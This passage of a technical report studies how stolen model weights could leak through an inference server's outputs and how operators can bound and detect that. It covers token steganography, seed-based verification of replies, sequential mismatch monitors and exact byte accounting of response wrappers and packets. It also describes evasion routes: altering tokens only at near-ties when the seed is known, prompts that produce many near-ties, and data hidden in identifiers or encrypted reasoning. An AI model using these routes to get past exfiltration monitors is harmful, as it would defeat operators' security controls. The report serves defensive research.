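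A commenter replied that attackers can hide data in text that reads normally. A model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence and picks among them at random. Rinberg and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which the attacker sends the most likely token for a 0 and the second most likely for a 1. More careful schemes use each token about as often as the model would, so the text also passes statistical tests. These schemes can hide almost as many bits of data as the text has bits of entropy, a measure of its unpredictability.

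Compression gives a rough measure of that unpredictability. In the compression experiments described earlier, chatbot replies shrank to about 1.4 bits per token at best, so ordinary replies can carry roughly 1.4 hidden bits per token, a twelfth of the ceiling. An accomplice could raise that figure by asking for unpredictable text, such as lists of random numbers.

### Re-running the model with the same seed

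Reading a reply can't show whether it is honest, because honest replies are random too. But the randomness comes from numbers that a program calculates from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can calculate the same numbers.

One common way to pick a token is to assign each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. If "mat" has a probability of 60%, "sofa" 30% and "floor" 10%, then "mat" occupies 0 to 0.6, "sofa" 0.6 to 0.9 and "floor" 0.9 to 1. The software draws a number and picks the token whose stretch it falls in. If the seed gives 0.25, the next word has to be "mat", so it would be suspicious if the server sent "sofa".

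The scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the exact version of the model and its software.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of the log and runs it through a trusted copy of the model.
3. It scores how well each logged token agrees with the token that the seed should have produced, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

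The verification server runs the logged prompt and reply through the model together and computes, at each position, which token should have come next given the logged text before it. It doesn't generate a new reply, because a single different word would change everything after it. The server can check all positions at once, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput of generating text.

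A mismatch can occur without tampering or a bug because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the server is handling. Rounding might move the boundary between "mat" and "sofa" from 0.600 to 0.599, which would change the word if the draw is 0.5995 but not if it is 0.25.

Such near-ties are rare. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared outputs across two types of GPU and different ways of running three open models. More than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest typically had only two or three candidates. Commercial services may be noisier. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the replies branched at about 5% of the points they passed through, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the researchers' own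 equipment.

### From mismatches to a limit on leakage

The scoring method, Token-DiFR, measures how badly a token missed. It suits software such as vLLM, which adds a random number, fixed by the seed, to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. The verification server repeats the sum and calculates:

gap = total for the token the seed picks − total for the token the server sent

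A match gives a gap of zero. Rounding could easily explain a tiny gap but not a wide one. Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap into an estimate of how likely ordinary numerical noise was to produce the token, and the operator sets a minimum. The tokens that meet it at position t form the admissible set, A_t. An attacker who sends only tokens that pass can choose only from this set, so:

hidden bits in a reply ≤ sum of log₂|A_t| over all positions

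where |A_t| is the number of tokens in the set. A position with one admissible token contributes nothing, since log₂(1) = 0, and a position with two contributes one bit. If a 500-token reply has ten positions with two admissible tokens and only one everywhere else, it can hide at most 10 bits, compared with 8,800 if every token were allowed. The operator doesn't have to guess which scheme the attacker uses.

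The estimate is imperfect, and in tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also checked how highly the model had ranked each token before the random numbers were applied. A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't. With the cutoff at eight, a suspicious token counts as at most 3 bits of leakage, because log₂(8) = 3. The operator can then reserve alarms for dangerous tokens, but someone still has to count the suspicious ones.

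### The measured limit

To see how tight the limit is, Rinberg and colleagues generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most that any attack could hide, rather than staging an attack.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the information a thief could hide in each token was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. The researchers estimate that a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so the maximum is about 17.2 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is 0.086 bits.

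The paper gives two figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged as dangerous. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, and the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably intended, since the paper's charts show the rate in percent and a later paper also gives it as 0.01%. If errors were independent, more than 99% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one flagged token at a 1% rate, compared with about 5% at 0.01%.

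| What the attacker can use | Hidden bits per token | Example host, per day | Time to steal 1 TB from a service emitting 500 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 17.6 | 1.9 GB | 22 hours |
| Natural-looking text | 1.4 | 150 MB | 11 days |
| Tokens within the verification limit | 0.086 | 9 MB | 6 months |

The 200-fold slowdown is measured against a channel that nobody would leave open. If the attacker already has to write natural-looking text, verification slows the theft by a factor of about 16. That is still a large gain, but compressing the weights sixteenfold would cancel it and cut the six months to about 12 days. However, the limit assumes that the attacker makes perfect use of every admissible token and that an accomplice can reproduce the model's probabilities, perhaps with a smaller model stolen earlier. A real theft would probably be slower.

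### How many replies to check

Verification is practical because the operator can check a sample of replies. If an attacker alters 1% of replies, the chance that n randomly chosen replies include at least one altered reply is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance reaches 99% at 460 replies, however many the service sends. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the operator needs to sample 12,460 replies to be 99% sure of including at least 100 altered ones. A service that sends 500 million replies a day would have to check about one in 40,000.

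The attacker must not be able to predict which replies will be sampled for checking, or they could hide data only in the others. They could also alter fewer replies, which makes the altered ones harder to find but slows the theft in proportion.

The operator may sample an altered reply and still not recognise it. If the attacker changes tokens only at near-ties, the reply contains the same kind of mismatches as an honest one, so the operator has to decide whether there are too many. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine scores across tokens and replies.

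### Detecting a patient attacker

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) studied that question in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* by simulating attacks on four open models. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match. Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone is very weak evidence of theft.

Their monitor looks for mismatches with wide gaps and accumulates evidence from one response to the next. It starts with a score of 1. If 10% of honest responses contain a mismatch beyond a certain gap, the monitor might multiply its score by 2.8 whenever a response contains one and by 0.8 whenever a response doesn't. With honest traffic, the score stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, while a sustained excess of mismatches makes it grow quickly. The real monitor averages seven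 such scores, each for a different gap, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The researchers proved that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and the serving system stay like those used for calibration.

When the attacker couldn't see the seed, the monitor caught every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and raised no alarms on honest ones. Such an attacker can't tell where near-ties will occur once the random numbers are applied, so some altered tokens miss by a wide margin.

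An attacker who knows the seed can alter tokens only at near-ties, and the monitor's ability to detect this varied by model. With Qwen3-32B, it detected every stream carrying 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 responses. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest responses from that model contain more wide-gap mismatches, which make the attacker's changes harder to detect. At 0.030 bits per token, a service emitting 500 billion tokens a day would need about 17 months to leak 1 TB, or about a month if the attacker compressed the weights sixteenfold. The monitor might do better with more data, since the researchers estimated its honest rates from only 125 responses per model and deliberately erred on the high side.

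For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. This flagged nearly every honest stream and completely missed the attacker who lacked the seed, because the altered tokens ranked high enough to count as suspicious rather than dangerous. The false alarms are unsurprising because the honest Qwen3-30B-A3B test set had about 70,000 tokens, so even an error rate of 0.01% would produce seven. Token scores seem useful mainly when added up over many responses.

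Keeping the seed secret helps the defender, but the inference server normally needs it to pick tokens. An operator could move token selection to a separate trusted machine, but this would require extra communication for every token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker took complete control of the server.

### Conditions and open questions

The limit on leakage holds only if the attacker can't choose the seeds. An attacker who chooses them can generate several honest replies and send whichever one conveys the intended message, and every reply will pass verification. Rinberg and colleagues' general threat model lets customers set seeds, but their detailed assumptions rule this out and also restrict repeated attempts. An operator would need to meet these stricter assumptions, with a trusted system generating the seeds.

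The scheme also assumes that the log is complete and that nobody can tamper with it. Who keeps the log is a question for later. The scheme does not cover side channels.

Prompts are a weaker point because the measurements used ordinary chats, and an accomplice could search for prompts that produce many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far this could raise the leakage. They did test prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, and the limit loosened only slightly.

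Neither team has tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could enlarge the admissible set. For one widely known version, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token added at the end, so the verification server can repeat the right calculation.

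Even a small remainder adds up at scale. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, considered a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. At about 0.1 hidden bits per token, an attacker who controlled all of the output could send out 1 TB in under three days. This is an extreme case, with about 70 times as many tokens as the 500-billion-a-day service, but it shows why the researchers want to remove the numerical noise itself. Inference is already exactly repeatable on many systems if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, and they note that DeepSeek has released software that keeps results identical when the batch size changes. With no noise, every admissible set would contain one token and the limit would fall to zero. The operator would still need the log, the seeds and the verification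 server to enforce that limit.

### Traffic outside the log

Verification covers only what the gateway logs. A program that copies weights to an outside address over a separate connection produces no prompt, reply or seed to check. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing their scheme with egress limits and a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which no message leaves without a matching request. That rule limits the number of messages, not their size, so an attacker could still attach extra data to a legitimate reply. A byte balance would detect the extra data if it exceeded the margin for error.

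The wrapper is a large part of this problem because text makes up less than 2% of the example host's payload, so even a perfect check of the tokens would leave the rest unexamined. An attacker could also replace an identifier in the wrapper with stolen data of the same length, which would change neither the tokens nor the byte count. The simplest remedy is for the gateway to discard the host's wrapper and write its own. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to network headers, where a device overwrites every field that a sender could fill freely. Their design, intended for checking compliance with international AI agreements, also records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving on the monitored lines. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint, so the operator has to store all of that data, whereas a byte balance needs only totals.

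If the operator verifies tokens, the byte count becomes the looser of the two checks. On the example host, the 5% margin on the byte count could hide more than a thousand times as much data as the wording of verified replies could.

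## How many bytes a token becomes in the response

The 5% margin on the example host was an assumption. To achieve it, an operator has to predict the length of the responses from the tokens the host emits. The length of the text is easy to calculate from the tokens, but the length of the wrapper around it depends on how the serving software divides up each reply. The figures below give the size of the finished response before compression, encryption or packet headers.

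### From tokens to text

A tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens, has a numbered vocabulary in which each token stands for a fixed string of bytes. To turn a reply into text, it looks up each token's number and joins the strings. An operator who logs the token numbers can therefore calculate the exact length of the text in bytes, while one who logs only the token count has to assume an average length per token.

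OpenAI tells customers to expect about four characters per token. That is reasonable for English, but the average changes with the kind of text. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* gives these averages, in bytes per token, for three widely used tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k_base | 4.97 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 4.99 | 3.07 | 2.85 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | 4.99 | 3.27 | 2.85 |

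According to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), OpenAI uses the first of these for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. Mathematics scores low partly because tokenizers usually split numbers into groups of one to three digits, while a common English word fits in a single token.

The average number of bytes per token also varies within code. In *TokAlign++* (2026), Llama 3's tokenizer averaged 4.49 bytes per token on Java but only 2.48 on VHDL, a language for designing chips. On Python it averaged 4.13, well above the 3.27 that *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports for a code sample that drew on short Python exercises. An operator therefore can't assume that a published average will fit its own customers.

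The number of characters per token varies less within prose than across different kinds of text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found that essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical writing. Across all eight kinds, the number varied nearly tenfold for most models, and emojis had the fewest characters per token. The range would be much narrower in bytes, because one emoji usually takes up at least four bytes.

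### Characters, bytes and escaping

Web responses normally use UTF-8, an encoding in which characters vary in length. English letters and digits take one byte each, many accented letters and symbols take two, and characters in most Asian scripts take three. In one of Anthropic's sample answers, "2 × 462", the multiplication sign takes two bytes and each digit takes one.

Characters are easy to confuse with bytes when measuring other languages. For Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari and Tamil, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* lists 1.74 bytes per token with OpenAI's tokenizer and 0.55 with Llama 3.1's. The lower figure can't be a count of bytes, because every token of ordinary text adds at least one. Both figures make sense as characters per token. At three bytes per character, they come to about 5.2 and 1.7 bytes per token, so an operator who used the printed figures would expect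 only a third of the text's actual bytes.

The choice of tokenizer matters most for languages that tokenizer vocabularies cover poorly. In *M-GATE* (2026), a comparison of models across many languages, Khmer text took about 13 times as many tokens as similar English text with Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers. With Google's tokenizer, no script took more than 3.4 times as many. If the Khmer and English texts have similar numbers of characters, a factor of 13 means that each Khmer token is roughly one byte.

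A character of several bytes can also be split across tokens. The software then can't send the character until it has the last of those tokens, so some tokens produce no text when they arrive.

JSON, the format most of these services use for their wrappers, also changes the byte count. It puts text between quotation marks and replaces certain characters inside it with codes, which is called escaping. Software can also escape characters that don't need it. A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* writes the curly apostrophe in "I’m" as `\u2019`, which takes six bytes where UTF-8 needs three. So the operator has to know which characters its own software escapes.

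### One streaming event, byte by byte

A streamed reply arrives as a series of events, each with its own wrapper. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* prints a sample in which Claude answers a question about the weather in San Francisco. One event delivers the single word "weather" in two lines. The first line gives the type of event. The second starts with the label "data: " and contains a JSON object with the event type again, the position of the text block in the reply, the kind of content and, at the end, the word itself. A blank line marks the end of the event. The bytes add up as follows:

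| Part of the event | Bytes |
|---|---|
| First line, with its line break | 27 |
| The label "data: " | 6 |
| JSON before the text | 77 |
| The text " weather", with its leading space | 8 |
| Closing quotation mark and brackets | 3 |
| Two line breaks | 2 |
| Total | 123 |

The wrapper takes up 115 of the 123 bytes. Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic prints events with a space after each colon and comma in the JSON, which adds eight bytes. A customer's program parses both versions the same way, but on the example host those eight spaces would add 6.9 GB a day, more than the 5.5 GB surplus in the earlier example.

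OpenAI's wrapper is larger. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists the fields in each text event, including an identifier, two position numbers, a sequence number and a list for token probabilities. If the identifier is as long as the one in OpenAI's sample response, an event takes up about 225 bytes before any text, close to the 250 assumed for the example host. The wrapper grows slightly during a long reply as the sequence number gains digits.

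Customers receive these formats, but a gateway may build them from a simpler one. An operator who measures traffic between the inference server and the gateway therefore needs to know the format used on that link.

### How the software divides up a reply

The sentence that contains " weather" is "Okay, let's check the weather for San Francisco, CA:". Anthropic's sample sends it in 13 events, apparently one per token, so 52 bytes of text take up 1,547 bytes. Another sample on the page sends a slightly longer sentence, of 56 bytes, in only three events, which take up 401 bytes, about a quarter as many.

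Streaming is optional. Unless the customer asks for it, as OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains, the server generates the whole reply and sends it in one piece. For a reply of 500 tokens at four bytes each, Anthropic's compact format gives roughly these sizes, including about 680 bytes for the events that open and close a stream:

| How the server sends the reply | Text | Wrapper | Total bytes |
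|---|---|---|---|
| One token per event | 2,000 | 58,200 | 60,200 |
| Five tokens per event | 2,000 | 12,200 | 14,200 |
| One final response | 2,000 | 230 | 2,230 |

The same 500 tokens can produce 27 times as many bytes in one format as in another. Language and subject matter cause much less variation. An operator who knows only the token count can't predict egress to within 5%, or even a factor of ten, unless every customer uses the same format.

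Some formats also send the text more than once. In OpenAI's, a closing event repeats the completed text, and the contents listed for three later events imply that each of them includes it again. A 2,000-byte reply would then add another 8,000 bytes at the end of the stream. (OpenAI also lists an optional padding field for some events.)

OpenAI's response object also repeats part of the customer's request. *Responses API streaming*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the customer's instructions and tool definitions among the fields. The object appears in three events, which mark the response as created, in progress and completed. A customer whose instructions and tools take up 10,000 bytes could therefore receive 30,000 extra bytes with a one-word answer.

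### Generated, emitted and billed tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and companies usually charge for these steps without showing them. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for everything else. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens and a 326-token answer. In the forum post *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a Google customer described a call that used 6,109 hidden tokens and returned no visible text.

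A ledger based on billed tokens would allow bytes for reasoning tokens as well as emitted ones. Suppose the example host's traffic resembled OpenAI's sample, so that it generated 5.5 billion reasoning tokens a day alongside its 864 million emitted tokens. At 254 bytes per token, the ledger would allow an extra 1.4 TB a day that the host has no reason to send. An attacker could use that allowance to send a 1 TB model in about 17 hours without creating a surplus.

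Subtracting the reasoning tokens removes most of the error, but Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the result as an approximation. In the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, the model replied "Hello, world!", which is four tokens. The usage record shows 214 output tokens, of which 192 are reasoning. The customer never saw 18 of the remaining 22. A reply in another forum thread explains that output totals can include invisible tokens besides reasoning tokens.

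The operator therefore has to count tokens as the server sends them. A gateway's usage record won't necessarily do this. Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)*, draft documentation for an open-source gateway, defines output tokens to include reasoning and notes that Envoy doesn't check the figures it receives. (False reports are a separate problem, and *Token Inflation* (2026) describes how they can defeat audits when the provider controls the evidence.)

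Hidden reasoning sometimes leaves the server in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block of reasoning comes with a "signature" containing an encrypted copy of the full text, even when the readable part is empty. The customer's program returns the signature with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI offers a similar encrypted field on request. If a service sends these copies, the expected byte count must include their actual length, but not a separate wrapper for each reasoning token.

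Other kinds of output separate the three counts in different ways:

| Output | Does the model generate it? | What the customer pays for | What the server sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of reasoning | No, a second model does | The full reasoning | The summary |
| Stopped or filtered reply | Yes, at least in part | Depends on the service and the reason | Whatever left before the stop |
| Tool call | Yes | Output tokens | The tool's name and escaped arguments |
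| Stored reply sent again | No | Depends on the service | The whole reply |
| Token probabilities | No, the software reports them | No extra output tokens | Numbers alongside each token |

When Anthropic summarizes a model's reasoning, the billed token count doesn't match what the customer receives, because it includes the hidden reasoning and omits the summary. If the model that writes the summary runs on another machine, the inference server also has to send it the full reasoning. That traffic should be included in the comparison only if it leaves the group of machines whose outgoing bytes are being measured.

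OpenAI lists a token limit, a content filter and a new instruction from the customer among the reasons a reply can stop early. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that when a safety filter declines a request before any output, the category of the refusal determines whether the customer pays. Neither the stop reason nor the billing rule shows how many bytes left the server. Usage figures also arrive at the end of a stream, so if a connection breaks halfway, the network meter can record bytes that have no matching token count. The safest record is a log of every piece the server sent.

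Tool calls, in which the model asks another program to do something, are sent as JSON inside JSON, so the quotation marks in the inner JSON must be escaped. In the weather sample, the argument `{"location": "San Francisco, CA"}` is 33 bytes long, and escaping its four quotation marks brings it to 37. Anthropic sends it in six events, each with a 129-byte wrapper, which makes 811 bytes in total. One of the six contains no text, and another ends before the last letter of "Francisco". Anthropic explains that its current models finish each value before the server cuts it into pieces, so these events don't correspond to tokens.

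The same sample lists 89 billed output tokens for a sentence, an argument and a tool name totaling 96 bytes. The model presumably also generated formatting that the server removed. The opposite happens in another sample, where Claude searches the web and the response includes page titles, addresses and encrypted page content that the model didn't write.

Services also use "caching" to mean two different things. Prompt caching saves the work of processing repeated input, but the model still generates a new reply, so the usual calculation applies. If the server instead stores a finished reply and sends it again, it generates no new tokens, so a ledger based on generated tokens would show more bytes sent than those tokens explain.

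Token probabilities can double the size of an event. A developer who requests them receives the probability of each chosen token and possibly those of several alternatives. An entry such as `{"token":" weather","logprob":-0.0312}` takes 38 bytes, so the chosen token and five alternatives add roughly 250 bytes.

### When the conversion changes

Average bytes per token must be measured again when a model's tokenizer changes. *Token Accounting Drift*, a blog post about reconciling token logs with invoices, reports that Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer produced up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Anthropic's launch announcement confirms this, giving a range of 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Anthropic's current pricing page puts the typical increase at about 30% and applies it to Claude 4.7 and later models.

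Individual texts can fall outside the range. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran Opus 4.7's system prompt through both tokenizers and got 5,039 tokens with the old one and 7,335 with the new one, an increase of 46%. In *M-GATE*, the new tokenizer averages 3.1 characters per token in English, compared with 4.2 to 4.8 for the other tokenizers.

If the same text is split into 30% more tokens, the average falls from four bytes per token to about 3.1. An operator who kept using the old average on the example host would expect 3.5 GB of text a day when the host was sending only 2.7 GB, so an attacker could send about 800 MB a day without exceeding the expected total. The error is small compared with the wrapper, but it wouldn't trigger an alert because it makes the expected figure too high.

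When a tokenizer changes, a single correction factor won't work for every customer, because the change in bytes per token can depend on language and subject. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer that was retrained with the same vocabulary size but more text from 44 languages on which it had done badly. The retrained version overtook GPT-4o's tokenizer on 33 more languages but fell behind it on eight others, including Greek, Korean and Polish. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) shows that OpenAI's newer tokenizers improved mainly on code, with much smaller differences for ordinary English and mathematics.

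*The Invisible Language Tax* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share a tokenizer, so an operator should tie each bytes-per-token average to a tokenizer version rather than a model name. The operator should also record a version number for the response format, because format changes can affect the average too. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic moved the short notes that the model writes between tool calls into blocks whose text is empty by default, which reduced the visible text for a reason unrelated to the tokenizer.

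### Three ways to estimate the payload

The crudest estimator multiplies the number of tokens by the average number of bytes per token. This average can include the wrapper, as the example host's figure of 254 bytes does, but it is correct only while the mix of languages, subjects and response formats stays the same.

An operator can do better by fitting a separate formula to each language and endpoint (an address that offers one kind of service):

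expected payload = a × responses + b × pieces + c × emitted tokens

Here a is the fixed number of bytes in each response, b is the number of bytes in the wrapper around each piece, and c is the average number of bytes of text per token. The operator can read a and b from the format and has to estimate only c. Random differences between replies largely cancel out over a day, but a change in what customers ask for doesn't. An accomplice could cause such a change by requesting text with unusually short tokens.

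Exact re-serialisation needs no averages. To serialise a response is to write it out in the format that travels over the network, and the operator repeats this step from the log:

1. The operator logs the text of each piece the server sends, together with its type and the values of any fields that vary, such as sequence numbers.
2. A separate machine passes the log through the same version of the formatting code that the server used.
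3. The machine counts the resulting bytes and compares them with the measured payload of that response.

This method doesn't require running the model. The log would also be small, because the example host sends only 3.5 GB of text a day.

To see how the methods differ, suppose an operator has calibrated a host on 500-token replies with one token per event and four bytes per token. Customers then start asking for code that averages 2.5 bytes per token, and a software update puts two tokens in each event. In Anthropic's compact format, a reply now takes 30,680 bytes:

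| Method | Expected bytes | Error | Room for an attacker on the example host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bytes per token | 60,180 | 29,500 too high | 51 GB a day |
| Fitted formula, with the old value of c | 31,430 | 750 too high | 1.3 GB a day |
| Exact re-serialisation | 30,680 | None | None |

The fitted formula is only 2.4% too high here because the wrapper is so large. If the server sent each reply as a single final response, the same error of 750 bytes per reply would make the formula about 50% too high. An operator should therefore set the margin in bytes, since a small percentage margin on replies with a large wrapper can leave room for more hidden data than a large percentage margin on plain text.

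Exact re-serialisation is the strictest of the three because it leaves no normal variation in payload length. If the logged pieces come to 30,680 bytes and the server sends 30,681, something is wrong with the response, the log or the formatting code. Any remaining errors come from faulty records, and these may be common. *Token Accounting Drift* describes gaps of 5% to 30% between companies' own token logs and their invoices, some caused by streams for which the software recorded no output tokens. The post recommends a test that fails whenever an update changes the token count of a known string. An operator could similarly check a set of known responses against their lengths in bytes.

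### Fields with a known length but unknown contents

Even an exact match in length doesn't show that every byte is legitimate. The reply in the weather sample has an identifier made up of "msg_" and 24 letters and digits. A machine that reproduces the response can predict the identifier's length but has to copy its value from the log. If the server can set those 24 characters freely, they can hold about 18 bytes of stolen data per reply. The example host sends 1.7 million replies of 500 tokens a day, which could carry 31 MB a day in total. At that rate, stealing 1 TB would take almost 90 years.

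Repeated identifiers can leak more data if nobody checks that the copies match. In OpenAI's format, each text event includes the identifier of the item it belongs to. The identifier in OpenAI's sample has 48 hexadecimal digits, which can hold 24 bytes. If an attacker could change it in every event, the example host could leak 20.7 GB a day, enough to lose a 1 TB model in 48 days. Requiring the identifier to stay the same throughout a reply would cut the leak to about 41 MB a day.

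Token probabilities are harder to check because re-running the model might not reproduce their last digits, which vary with rounding. The operator could send fewer digits.

Encrypted reasoning could hide the most stolen data. If the example host produces 5.5 billion reasoning tokens a day at four bytes each, and encryption doesn't change their size, it would send about 22 GB of data a day that looks random to anyone without the key. Weights compressed to 62.5 GB would fit into three days of this data. A trusted machine with the key could decrypt each copy and compare it with the logged reasoning, which inference verification could then check like any other text. Most encryption schemes add a short random value to each message, often 12 bytes, which would remain unchecked unless the trusted machine generated it.

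## What compression, encryption, transport and retries do to the count

Exact re-serialisation predicts the length of a finished response, but a network counter measures the packets that carry it. Before the response reaches the counter, the host can change the number of bytes without changing the number of tokens. It encrypts the response, divides it into packets and adds headers to each one. It may also compress the response, pad it or send parts of it twice.

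Most of the additions to the byte count have a known size because the host has to follow public standards to communicate with other machines. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of these standards as numbered documents called RFCs.

### From one event to one packet

Suppose the example host sends the gateway a single event, with 4 bytes of text in a 250-byte wrapper, over an encrypted connection.

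TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, packs data into records. Under Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current standard for TLS 1.3, each record starts with an unencrypted five-byte header, and the encrypted part includes one extra byte for the content type. The cipher adds more bytes, depending on the algorithm. AES-GCM, which compliant software normally has to support, adds a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering, bringing the total to 22 bytes per record.

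TCP, the protocol that delivers data in order and resends whatever gets lost, has a 20-byte header. *RFC 7323* (Borman, Braden and colleagues, 2014) describes an optional timestamp that adds up to 12 more bytes. The IPv4 header, which holds the internet addresses, takes another 20. Together these come to as many as 52 bytes, the same total given by GermanCoding, a personal blog. Ethernet then puts the packet in a frame, which adds 18 bytes of addresses, type and checksum.

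254 + 22 + 52 + 18 = 346 bytes

At that size, the host's 219.5 GB of daily payload becomes 299 GB on the network. The total falls if the host sends several events together, because they share headers:

| How the host sends five events | Total bytes | Average per event | Example host, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five TLS records in five packets | 1,730 | 346 | 299 GB |
| Five TLS records in one packet | 1,450 | 290 | 251 GB |
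| One TLS record in one packet | 1,362 | 272 | 235 GB |

The daily count varies by 64 GB across the three rows, even though the tokens, the text and the wrappers are identical. That variation is almost six times what a thief could hide in the 5% margin. The grouping can also change during the day, since events tend to accumulate and be sent together when the host or the network is busy. An operator who measured the average in a quiet hour would then expect too many bytes in a busy one.

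Headers add much less to a reply that the host sends in one piece. The 2,230-byte final response in the earlier example needs one TLS record and two ordinary packets, which add 7%. *End-to-End Data Movement* (2025) describes larger frames, of about 9,000 bytes, as common on links of 10 gigabits per second and above, and the whole response would fit in one.

These sums leave out the few bytes that HTTP adds to each piece, and they assume IPv4. Switching to IPv6, which has a 40-byte header, would add 17 GB a day if each event were sent in its own packet.

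### Subtracting the headers

An operator who counts packets as well as bytes doesn't need to know how the host grouped its events. If every packet has 70 bytes of TCP, IP and Ethernet headers, then:

bytes in TLS records = counted bytes − 70 × packets

With one event per packet, this gives 298.9 − 60.5 = 238.5 GB. With five events in one record and one packet, it gives 235.4 − 12.1 = 223.3 GB. The remaining difference comes from TLS. Record headers are unencrypted, so a probe on the line can count records without the key. Subtracting 22 bytes per record brings both figures to 219.5 GB, which is exactly the size of the payload.

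The subtraction is exact only if the header sizes are right, and header sizes vary. For example, packets that open a connection carry extra options, and so do some packets that report missing data. A probe can read each header's actual length instead of assuming 70 bytes.

The operator also has to know which bytes the counter includes. Flick (2003), in *Definitions of Managed Objects for the Ethernet-like Interface Types*, specifies that the standard byte counters on a network port cover the whole frame with its checksum, but not the preamble, a short signal that precedes each frame. A separate set of counters defined by the IEEE, the body behind Ethernet, covers only the data inside the frame. On a Linux machine, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Interface statistics*, the byte count should include the frame header but not the checksum. For events sent one at a time, the readings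 would be:

| Counter | Bytes per event | Example host, per day |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE counter, data only | 328 | 283 GB |
| Linux counter on the host | 342 | 295 GB |
| Standard port counter | 346 | 299 GB |

The four-byte checksum alone accounts for 3.5 GB a day, as much as all the text that the host sends.

The host's egress arrives at a switch as incoming traffic. Flick explains that the incoming byte counter includes frames that the port then discards, while the matching packet counters leave them out. An operator who used these counters would subtract too few headers and find a false surplus. On an outgoing port, the packet counters include packets that were never sent, so the operator would subtract too many headers and get a total that is too low. The operator can correct for both problems using the separate counters for discards and errors.

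Older byte counters can also overflow. *RFC 2863* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000) defines a 32-bit and a 64-bit version of the counter. The 32-bit version returns to zero after about 4.3 GB, which the example host would reach every 21 minutes. A monitoring system that missed one of these resets would undercount by 4.3 GB. Either version can jump when the equipment restarts, so the standard provides a timestamp for the most recent jump.

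### Ordinary compression

Web servers often compress responses with gzip or Brotli. These are general-purpose methods that need no language model, unlike the compression in Greenblatt's proposal. Both replace a repeated string with a short instruction to copy the earlier one, and both give common symbols shorter codes. Gzip can copy from the previous 32 kilobytes. Brotli can copy from much further back and has a built-in dictionary of strings common on the web.

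A stream of events compresses well with these methods because its wrappers are almost identical. After the first event, the compressor outputs only a few copying instructions, the new text and any changed digits in the sequence number. If this reduces an average event from 254 bytes to 25, the host's daily payload falls from 219.5 GB to 21.6 GB. Each event sent on its own then takes up 117 bytes including headers, which make up nearly four-fifths of that total.

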